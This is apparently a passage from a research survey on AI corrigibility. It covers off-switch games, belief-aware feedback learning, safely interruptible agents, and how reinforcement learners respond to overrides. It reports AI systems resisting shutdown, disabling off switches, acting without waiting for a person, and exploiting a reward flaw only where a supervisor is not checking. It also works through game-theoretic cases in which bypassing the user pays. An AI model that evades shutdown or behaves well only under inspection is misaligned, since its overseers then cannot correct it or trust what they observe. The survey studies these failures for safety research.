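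The other two terms are about evidence. The value of observation, *v*, runs from 0, when observations reveal nothing, to 1, when they reveal the state. It comes from *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007), which gives the example of a sensor that shows the true state with some probability and otherwise a random one. The sensor's value of observation is that probability. A sensor that is right 95% of the time about two states has a value of 0.9. In the last term, informative observations pull the beliefs together, more strongly when the gap is large. The middle term works against this effect. Its *ε* measures how wrong the person is about the sensor, and if she is wrong enough, a reading can drive the two beliefs apart.

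This happens at the start of the rover example. The gap is zero before any reading, 0.41 after one good reading, and 0.49 after two, because the AI is now almost certain and her belief has hardly changed. It then falls to 0.44 after three good readings and 0.10 after eleven.

The bound doesn't guarantee that a reading will narrow a disagreement of this size, because the middle term is about 1.7 and the last term can never subtract more than about 0.4. It gives that guarantee only if she already puts the sensor's accuracy at roughly 90% or higher and the two beliefs are about as far apart as they can be. The beliefs in the example do converge, so the bound is very loose and is little help in estimating how many readings an AI would need.

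The printed formula is also flawed because its last term uses the gap from before the world changed. If *α* is 1 and the person is exactly right about the sensor, the bound becomes negative, which is impossible for a gap. The proof works if the last term uses the gap that remains after the change. Nothing changes in RockSample, so the two versions agree there.

In practice, an AI usually can't change how fast the world mixes, so under Çelikok and colleagues' analysis its only option is to take more measurements. Each measurement takes time, and at some point that time is worth more than her agreement. They call the analysis preliminary, and their two simulations don't test it because the person and the AI can see the state in both.

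The theorem also depends on two conditions that may not hold for people. The first is that neither party's probability for any state may fall below a floor, the number *μ* in the formula. Even-Dar and colleagues studied a program that tracks a hidden state with a slightly wrong model, and they created such a floor by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the program's belief after every step, so that it never ruled out any state for good. Nobody can build that step into a user's thinking. The second condition is that the AI is right about the sensor, which Çelikok and colleagues' version assumes. If the AI were wrong, the same dozen readings would lead her to adopt its mistake.

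They do mention a more promising route, in which the person may learn how accurate the sensor is as she goes along. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the sensor is 95% accurate, and that otherwise it is 55% accurate. The rover measures ten rocks from a distance, then drives to each one, as she wanted, and all ten readings turn out to be right. Her 5% estimate rises to about 93%, and from then on one good reading is enough to take her past the 90% mark. Settling the argument about the sensor once takes less effort than settling it again for every rock. They also suggest letting the AI explain its reasoning by showing her its predictions, which the experiments did not allow.

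### Crediting feedback to what the person believed

An override is one kind of feedback, and the same confusion affects the others. Developers commonly train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare examples of an AI's behaviour and it learns to produce what they rate highly. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball, so they gave it a good rating.

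Taken at face value, the rating means that people like to see a hand in front of a ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the rating to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the AI knows that she thought the hand had grasped the ball, it can conclude that she likes grasping, and the mistaken rating becomes useful. (If it doesn't, the training rewards behaviour that only looks good, which a later section covers.)

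Lang had earlier worked with a theory that treated a belief as a probability distribution over every sequence of events that might have happened. He and Forré now consider this unrealistic. They think people judge behaviour by its features, which are high-level properties such as "the ball was grasped" or "the code is simple". Each feature is present to some degree, and a person likes or dislikes it to some degree.

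The true value of a piece of behaviour is the sum, over all features, of how strongly each feature is actually present times how much she likes it. Her feedback is the same sum, except that it uses how strongly she *believes* each feature is present. The feature belief function turns what she sees into those believed strengths. If the AI knows this function, it can work backwards from her feedback to her likes and dislikes, and then apply them to what really happened.

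Lang and Forré illustrate this with a person who evaluates code. The believed strengths in the table are theirs, and the scores are invented. They assume she values validity at 2, simplicity at 1, a syntax error at −1 and a security vulnerability at −10.

| Code block | What she believes it contains | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vulnerability 1, validity 1 | −8 |
| 2 | Syntax error 1, validity 1 | 1 |
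| 3 | Simplicity 1, validity 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Syntax error 3, validity 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Validity 1 | 2 |

Block 5 also has a vulnerability, which she misses. Suppose first that she has seen only blocks 2 to 5. An AI that knows her beliefs can work out from her scores how she values validity, simplicity and syntax errors. But it learns nothing about how she values vulnerabilities, because as far as she knows she has never seen one. Her scores fit an AI that avoids vulnerabilities just as well as one that inserts them on purpose.

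Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean all the ways a scoring rule can fit all of the person's feedback and still differ from the true one. A human belief model is complete when the ambiguity is zero. One way to achieve this is to show the person enough varied examples that the features of any possible behaviour can be written as a weighted combination of what she believed about the examples.

She doesn't have to be right about every example. If the AI also shows her block 1, where she notices the vulnerability, the model becomes complete. Block 5 shows that plain valid code is worth 2 to her, and block 1 scores 10 less, so a vulnerability is worth −10. The AI gets this right even though she was wrong about block 5, partly because it knows she was wrong.

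The theory assumes that she can put an exact number on everything she sees. An override carries much less information, since it only shows that one option was better than another by more than the override cost.

### Covering a model nobody can write down

The larger difficulty is that nobody has a list of the features a person cares about, let alone a record of what she believed about each one. Lang and Forré therefore look for a belief model that can substitute for the person's real one. One belief model covers another if, whatever the person likes and dislikes, it can reproduce both the true values and the feedback that the other model gives. They prove that if a model covers the person's real one and is also complete, the AI can infer her values correctly without knowing the real model.

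A more permissive model is more likely to cover the evaluator's own but less likely to be complete. In Lang and Forré's example, a hand can press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator watches from below and can't see which row anything is in. She cares whether the hand is over the button, but not whether the whole scene is rotated or mirrored. A model that tracks every layout separately but gives mirror images the same value covers hers and is complete. A more permissive model, which lets mirror images have different values, also covers hers but isn't complete. It can't rule out that she likes one layout exactly as much as she dislikes its mirror image, because the two look the same from below and their values would cancel out in her feedback.

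To find such a model in practice, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. A foundation model's internal representations would replace the hand-written list of features, both for what really happened and for what the person believes happened. The AI would learn to predict her feedback from the believed features, then apply what it learned to the real ones. Lang and Forré show that covering holds if the same linear translation converts the model's features into hers for both the facts and her beliefs. They hope such a translation exists because research on sparse autoencoders has produced linear translations from a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret.

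Lang and Forré describe this as a preliminary proposal, and nobody appears to have published a test of it since. The closest work is *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for the easier problem of inferring a user's beliefs. It tests six AI models and uses another language model to grade their answers. The grader's marks for inferred beliefs matched those of human evaluators in about 87% of the sampled cases. A good result on such a benchmark would show that a model can describe what a user believes, but not that training on feedback corrected as Lang and Forré propose leads to better behaviour.

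### If the AI is wrong about what she believed

The code example can at least show how the method fails. If the AI assumes that she notices everything in blocks 2 to 5, as ordinary training from feedback in effect does, it will infer that she saw the vulnerability in block 5 and still gave the block a 2. Since blocks 2 and 4 show that validity alone is worth 2, it will conclude that vulnerabilities don't matter to her.

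With the correct belief model, the AI would know that it had learned nothing about vulnerabilities. The wrong model gives it a definite but false answer, and because that model fits all four scores perfectly, the AI can't detect the error from the data. In Lang and Forré's terms, the wrong model is complete but doesn't cover hers. Designers can check whether a model is complete by looking at it, but to check whether it covers hers they would have to compare it with her real beliefs, which they don't have.

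More varied examples give some protection. If she also scores block 1, then blocks 1 and 5 have the same features under the wrong model, yet she gave one −8 and the other 2. The AI can take this contradiction as a sign that it has misjudged what she saw. If it averages the two scores instead, it will score a vulnerability at −5 instead of −10.

The AI can also err in the other direction. Suppose she did notice the vulnerability in block 5 and didn't mind, because the code will only ever run on her own computer. An AI that assumes she missed it will disregard her approval. If it started out believing that everyone hates vulnerabilities, it will keep believing that and may spend hours fixing code she was happy with.

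This second error is more worrying for overrides, because an AI with a model of the person's mistakes can explain away any instruction it would otherwise have to follow. The AI in the rover example could attribute every override to her low opinion of the sensor. Before it treats an override as a mistake, it should show her what it thinks she missed and see whether she changes her mind. If it points out the vulnerability and she still approves the code, or measures the rock up close and she still tells it to drive on, it should accept that her instruction reflects what she wants.

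## When an AI with private information should wait for a person

In the helper-AI and centaur models, the person could override every action before it took effect. But an AI that sends emails or runs code can often act before anyone can object, and then the person has a say only if the AI waits for her. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when an AI has a reason to wait.

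According to a well-known argument, which the researcher Stuart Russell put as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", an AI usually won't wait for a person who might shut it down. It doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, because almost any goal is harder to reach once it is off.

### Act, switch off or wait

In the off-switch game, the AI is considering a single action. It has three options:

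- It can act at once, without giving the person a say. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The person and the AI have the same payoff. The person knows what the action is worth to her, but the AI has only a probability distribution over that value.

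Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it waits for a person who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is the best option, with an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Waiting is still the best option when the AI is more confident. If the chance that the action is good is 0.9, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9. The extra 2 comes from the harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be good or bad. The same reasoning applies to any free information, which can't make a decision worse on average if one uses it properly.

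The AI has to treat her answer as evidence about what she wants. Suppose it instead assumes that she will block the action half the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 3.5, half the 7 it expects from acting, so it prefers to act.

Uncertainty gives the AI a reason to wait, but in the researchers' simulations, making it more uncertain than its evidence justified also made it less useful to its customers, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also point out that the person is the only source of information in their game. An AI that could learn what she wants in some other way might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

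### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler pressing it would be very little evidence that the car was driving badly.

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. With the 0.9 belief, waiting is worth

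*0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e*.

Acting is worth 7, so the AI should act without her once *e* is above 2/11, or about 18%. With the 0.6 belief, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off until *e* reaches about 43%. An AI that is less sure of itself should therefore accept a less reliable supervisor. If it is certain that the action is worth 10, even a tiny error rate makes acting better than waiting.

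People presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows an action of value *U* with probability *1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))*, where a larger *β* means more random choices. If *β* is 5, she allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time. With a 0.9 belief that the action is good, waiting is worth about 7.9, so the AI waits. If *β* is 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.3, so the AI acts without waiting.

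They also derive a general formula for an AI whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

*σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)*.

Here *π(U)* is the probability that she allows an action worth *U*, and *π′(U)* is how quickly that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that she reverses the AI's best guess. The first term is what her reversals gain because they depend on how good the action is, and it grows with the AI's uncertainty. The second term is what they would lose on average if they were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

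More recent versions keep this trade-off. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), the AI is separately uncertain about whether the action is better than shutdown and whether the person will act rationally. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preferences, and the AI uses them to estimate what she values. If she isn't fully rational, the AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the 18% threshold shows that uncertainty isn't always enough.

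In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. They prove that a robot that infers the person's preferences from her orders, and acts on its best estimate, does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. Blind obedience is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. As the robot learns more about her, it obeys less, until it follows her orders only when they are right.

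The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person, and Milli and colleagues think it almost certainly won't. If the robot's list of things the person might care about leaves something out, the robot obeys less than it should. For example, a car whose model includes speed and safety but not scenery would treat an order to take the coast road as a mistake. Irrelevant items on the list make the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now, partly by giving the robot a more complex model than it seems to need.

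### An AI with the wrong values or beliefs

In the original game, a wrong belief does little harm if the person never makes mistakes, because the AI waits whenever it has any real doubt about the action. It can do a lot of harm when the AI knows that she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, but the AI puts the probability at 0.99, and the person errs 5% of the time. The AI expects 9.7 from acting and about 9.4 from waiting, so it acts. It gets −2 on average, when waiting would have given it 5.3.

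Carey (2017) makes a similar objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, using an AI whose reward function may contain an error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) The AI can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever she says, because it prefers that action at either value.

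This loses 50 in 5% of all cases. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. Giving her a shutdown button doesn't help if the AI can choose whether to obey it, since the faulty AI has no incentive to. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey the button, she can order the safe action and press the button if the AI disobeys. She then gets a payoff of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

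But the faulty AI will avoid situations where the button works, if it can. Designers might reward it for shutting down. If the reward is large, an AI without the error will shut itself down too, and the person gets nothing. If the reward only matches what the AI expected to gain by continuing, the AI has no reason to resist once it has reached the button. But it will still go around the button for even a trivial additional reward.

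Carey says that a wrong prior can cause the same failures. He argues that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, instead of on the AI's whole picture of human values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes Milli and Carey as debating whether it is a feature or a bug that the AI decides how much weight a shutdown instruction deserves. Carey's examples show that the original theorem offers no protection against the kind of fault an off switch is there for, but they can't show how often these failures would happen, because he chose the error rate and the losses himself.

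### Repeated rounds and the cost of asking

The off-switch game assumes that the game ends after one decision and that asking the person carries no penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes these assumptions one at a time. An AI is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

In their repeated game, the AI has 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. It proposes the bad one first, and the person tells it to shut down. The AI correctly concludes that this action is bad, but if it shuts down it will never find out about the other one. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action next. A third answer, "wait", can fix this by letting the person reject the proposal without shutting the AI down. If she still chooses shutdown, the AI knows she has no use for its other actions either.

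It is also unrealistic to assume that questions take none of the person's attention. With the 0.9 belief and a person who makes no mistakes, waiting was worth 2 more than acting. If reading and answering the question takes attention worth more than 2, the AI should act without asking. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion. Nobody would want a robot that interrupted them this often, even though it would be perfectly corrigible.

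They suggest that an AI which skips some questions but still shuts down when told to may be close enough to corrigible to prevent the worst outcomes. This depends on how well it judges its own uncertainty. In a comment on the post, Gleave imagines an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. If she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes. He agrees that Carey's objection is a real problem, but adds that any method can fail if implemented wrongly.

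### When the AI also knows something

In the original game, only the person has private information. But an AI that reads all her email, or checks code she hasn't seen, has private information too. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player observe only part of the situation. It assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that both players share the same payoff, so the AI's only reason to avoid shutdown is to get a better result for both.

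Their main example is about deleting files. A user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. Her AI assistant has code for deleting the files, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. Only the assistant knows which code it has. If the code runs, both receive the payoff in the table. If it doesn't, both receive 0.

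| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes a 1.0 computer, while legacy code on 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. The four cases are equally likely, so the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

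The AI can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. The user gives the same answers as before, but a 1.0 user with legacy code now gets her files deleted. The average still rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues find that no other pair of policies does as well. The user therefore does best on average when the AI bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

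They also examine two limiting cases. If the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always leave the decision to her without losing anything, and if the AI knows everything she knows, it never needs to ask. In both cases, whoever knows more can work out what the other would have done and change it if it was a mistake. Neither player has to know the whole situation for this to work. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because the AI has no information that the person lacks.

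### Why the AI may ask a better-informed person less

An AI should not always ask more as the person learns more, although the limiting cases suggest that it should. Garber and colleagues show this by changing the file example. The operating system now has three equally likely versions, and the code has two equally likely types, A and B. Only the AI knows the code's type.

| Her version | Type A | Type B |
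|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of her version. She refuses if it is a 1, because running the code is then worth −3/4 on average, and agrees if it is a 2. The AI does best by asking every time, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full version number, she still refuses on 1.0. But on 1.1 the code is worth 1/2 on average, so she now agrees, which is right for type B but wrong for type A. If the AI asked about type A code, she would refuse it on 1.0, where it is worth 1, and allow it on 1.1, where it loses 2. Her answers about type A have become worse because she knows more. So the AI runs type A code without asking and waits only when it has type B. The average payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

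Keeping information from the AI doesn't reliably make it ask more either. In another example, an assistant offers to fix bugs for a programmer, who is a novice or an expert. Only she knows her skill level, and only the assistant sees whether there are few, some or many bugs. The corresponding payoffs are 2, 3 and 4 for a novice, and −4, −1 and 2 for an expert. An assistant that can distinguish all three levels asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, for an average payoff of 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few bugs and otherwise goes ahead. Having less information therefore makes the assistant ask less often, and the average payoff falls to 5/3.

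But more information never lowers the payoff when the person and the AI both play as well as possible. It gives them new ways to separate good cases from bad ones, and the best of these may require more or fewer questions. So a designer can't tell whether the user is better off now by counting how often the AI defers.

### More messages, fewer questions

Garber and colleagues let the AI and the person exchange one round of messages, without penalty, before the AI acts. If the AI can report everything it has seen, it can always defer, because the person then knows all that it knows. The AI never needs to defer if the person can report everything to it.

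When an AI can send only a few different messages, giving it one more can make it defer to a person less often. In one example, the AI sees which of three kinds of case it faces. Suppose two kinds are rare, at 10% each, and the third makes up the other 80%, though the example allows other probabilities. In the rare cases, a wrong decision is very harmful and the right one depends on what the person can see. In the common case, acting is good on average. If the AI can't send any information, it does best by asking every time, with an average payoff of 7.5. If it can choose between two messages, it can use them to tell the person which rare case it faces, and handle the common case alone. The average payoff rises to 9.75, and the AI asks only 20% of the time. If it also asked about the common case, it would have to reuse one of the messages, which would make that message less informative.

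The printed example doesn't quite prove this, because an AI that always asks can also reach 9.75 by using one message for both the common case and a rare one. Changing one of the 12 payoffs from 1.25 to 1.875 fixes the example. Asking 20% of the time is then strictly better than always asking, and always asking is still best without messages. With a third message, the AI could report exactly what it saw and go back to asking every time.

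In another example, the AI asks the person less often when she loses the ability to send it one of two messages, although one might expect it to need her answers more.

### What being asked tells the person

In the file deletion game, the AI runs legacy code without asking, so a user who knows its policy can infer that the code is modern when the AI asks. Garber and colleagues therefore describe deferral as a form of implicit communication. This information doesn't change the user's answers in this game, but it does in others.

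One of their simpler examples shows the difference. The person and the AI each see a number, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match, and not acting is worth 0. Suppose the AI acts when it sees a 1 and asks the person first when it sees a 2. The person knows this, so when the AI asks, she allows the action if her own number is 1 and refuses if it is 2. The average payoff is 3/4. If she ignores what the AI's question implies about its number, acting seems to be worth 1/2 on average whichever number she has, so she always agrees, and the average payoff is only 1/2.

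The signal is useful only if she correctly understands the AI's policy. An AI that acts on 2 and asks about 1 could do equally well with a person who knew its policy. If an update switched the AI to this policy and nobody told her, she would allow the action when both numbers were 1 and refuse it when hers was 2 and the AI's was 1. The average would fall to 0, which is worse than if she had ignored the signal.

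Garber and colleagues also study a person they call unaware of the AI. She ignores the signal and decides from her own observation alone, like the machine-optimistic person in the override game. She may be more realistic than a person who plays perfectly, because in experiments they cite, people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two levels deep. Her policy is also much easier to compute than the best joint policy, which is NP-hard to find in general.

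More information can lower the payoff with this person. Suppose she sees one of three equally likely situations, and the AI sees one of two equally likely types of action.

| Situation | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she sees the exact situation, she agrees only in situation 1, because situation 2 is worth −1/2 on average. The AI does best by always asking, and the average payoff is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. Now suppose she can only tell whether she is in situation 3. Situations 1 and 2 together are worth 1/4 on average, so she agrees unless she is in situation 3. The AI then asks about type A and switches itself off for type B, and the average payoff rises to (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2 even though she knows less.

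A person who understood the AI's policy would lose nothing by seeing the exact situation. If the AI asked only about type A, she would know that situation 2 was worth 2, agree, and get the same 1/2. The harm arises when she knows her own situation in detail but has no model of the AI. This also gives the AI a reason to prefer that she see less, as a later section discusses. More information for the AI never lowers the payoff with an unaware person, because the AI can predict her answers and plan around them.

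### What the results lose without their assumptions

Garber and colleagues assume a common payoff, one round, free feedback, a rational person, and a game whose structure both players know. Their results depend on these assumptions in different ways.

The argument for letting a better-informed AI decide alone depends heavily on the AI and the person having a common payoff. It doesn't require her to be rational or questions to carry no penalty, since the AI never asks her. If the AI has Carey's sign error, knowing more only makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal, and she has no chance to correct it. As AI systems come to have more information than their users, this argument will apply to more of their decisions, so any mistake in their goals will matter more. Overman and Bayati similarly warn, based on the game, that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown.

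A common payoff may also leave out some of what the person wants. The user in the file deletion game may want the AI to ask before it runs anything on her computer, even if fewer files get deleted. The payoffs don't include that wish, so she wouldn't necessarily choose the policy worth 7/4. Garber and colleagues argue more generally that payoff functions often can't express everything people care about.

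The argument for always asking a better-informed person fails more easily. Suppose the user in the file deletion game can see both her version and the code. Asking about legacy code is then worth 1.5 on average, and running it without asking is worth 1. The AI should run the legacy code without asking if each question takes more than 0.5 worth of time and attention. It should also do so if questions take no time or attention but she gives the wrong answer more than 25% of the time.

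Repeated rounds can also remove the AI's reason to ask. If the same user comes back with more files to delete, the AI already knows from her answer about modern code which version she has. It then knows everything she knows, so under the limiting result it never needs to ask her again. The AI will keep running the wrong code if she later upgrades her computer without telling it.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* assumes that both players start from the same known prior, which Garber and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice. They leave open how people and AIs with different priors would play, and they don't know whether their examples resemble common real-world situations. The examples prove that a simple rule such as "tell the person more and the AI will ask more" can fail, but they don't prove that it usually fails.

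### Giving the AI a separate reason to wait

In all of these games, the AI waits only when it expects a better result from waiting. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game by replacing the single payoff with several objectives in strict order of priority. The safety objectives come before the task, so no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. One safety objective penalizes any first move that permanently removes later options. In the file deletion game, an AI that put asking before the task would ask about legacy code too, and the pair would get 1 instead of 7/4. A designer worried about an error like Carey's might accept the lower payoff.

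Researchers also disagree about what such an AI should do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game in which the AI can block its own shutdown or cause it. It requires a safe AI to do neither, and to work effectively while it is on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that the AI not cause its own shutdown, because an AI may be right to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. It also defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, since people may want different shutdown behaviour in different cases. For example, designers could require a car to stop when an adult asks it to, but not when a toddler does.

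## What a learning agent takes from being overridden

The AI in an off-switch game works out its policy before it meets the person. Many AI systems instead learn by trial and error, so every override during training becomes part of their data. Such a system may learn that the overridden action was a bad idea, or it may learn to act where nobody can stop it. It can also learn nothing from the override, which some researchers have tried to achieve.

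*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though the person only meant to deal with the rain.

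Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent neither resists nor seeks interruptions. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that the agent seems to have decided to stop by itself. They also make the stop button work only with some probability, which rises towards 1 over time. If the button always worked, the agent might never learn what happens after the point where people stop it.

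"Safely Interruptible Agents" assumes that the designer has already given the agent the correct reward, so the agent would have nothing to learn from an override. The AIs in the earlier sections treated overrides as evidence about what the person wants or believes, but a safely interruptible agent ignores that evidence. If its reward is wrong, it will keep trying the same thing and the person will have to keep stopping it.

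### Chosen actions and executed actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this problem with a modified-action Markov decision process (MDP). In an ordinary MDP, the action the policy picks is the one executed. The modified version adds a rule that gives the probability of each action being executed, given the state and the agent's policy. The rule can represent a person's override, an automatic safety filter or a damaged motor. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it act.

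In an ordinary MDP, the standard learning objectives all lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt prove that this is no longer true when someone can change the agent's actions.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, it updates the entry for the executed action, using the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the warehouse robot goes outside and tries to carry a box, but the person shuts it down. The reward of 0 goes into the entry for shutting down, and the entry for carrying the box stays at 1. Going outside also keeps its value of 1 (ignoring discounting and anything after this trip), because the update uses the value of the best next action even if the robot won't be free to take it. The robot will therefore keep going outside, however often it rains.

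Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action instead of the best one. When people can override the agent, this could mean either of two things:

- Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's own policy picks, so it ignores overrides, as Q-learning does.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually takes place. Going outside is then worth 0.5, and the robot stays inside.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides only when it looks ahead. If the robot ended up outside anyway, it would still try to carry the box.

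Evolution strategies test whole policies and repeatedly adjust them toward higher reward, without tracking which action led to which reward. They therefore adapt to every effect of being overridden, including the effect on the present action.

Langlois and Everitt describe two ways an agent might avoid overrides. It can move to situations where they are less likely, for example by hiding or by disabling its off switch. It can also change its policy so that it doesn't trigger them, for example by looking harmless during an inspection. Agents trained with evolution strategies have an incentive to do both, while those trained with empirical Sarsa have an incentive only to seek situations where overrides are less likely. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa have neither incentive.

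Their proof for Q-learning requires the agent to take every action in every state again and again, including the actions a person wants to stop. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a supervisor who blocks a dangerous action every time, because the agent never takes that action.

### Behaving well only in the test

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a small task in which the agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other one 10% of the time. The agent can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in the simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, for 1 in the simulation or 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

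Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
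| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking, but they needed far more training data than the other algorithms.

The Q-learning agent first behaved as intended and then switched to a policy that earned less, because it never took the supervisor into account. Langlois and Everitt argue that it may still be one of the most preferable agents, because it tries to exploit the flaw openly and so lets the supervisor see that something is wrong with the reward.

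They also ran two navigation tasks. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replaced 90% of its actions. Here Q-learning and virtual Sarsa made the mistake of drinking it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions won't learn to avoid overrides, but it also won't learn to avoid harming itself in this way.

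Designers can sometimes get both right by choosing what the algorithm records. If it records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, the stumbling counts as part of the environment and the agent learns to avoid the bottle. For overrides, it should record the executed action. This fix doesn't work for the supervisor in the simulation task, whose decision depends on what the agent would do elsewhere.

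All of this applies only while the AI is still learning. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. By that definition, a trained policy that no longer changes is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. If a person starts overriding an AI after its training ends, the overrides can't change its policy until its developers train it again.

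REINFORCE behaved differently from all the other algorithms Langlois and Everitt studied, and they did not work out exactly how. It is an early policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions according to the rewards that follow them. Developers often use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so these results don't show what such a model would learn from being overridden.

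### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati also use policy gradients, but they avoid this problem by freezing a finished AI's policy and training only a small layer on top of it. The frozen policy proposes an action, and the layer chooses whether to play (act without permission) or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
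| **AI asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can keep the action, replace it or shut the AI down |

An override therefore affects only the reward of the added layer, which learns when asking is worthwhile. The frozen policy does not learn from the override.

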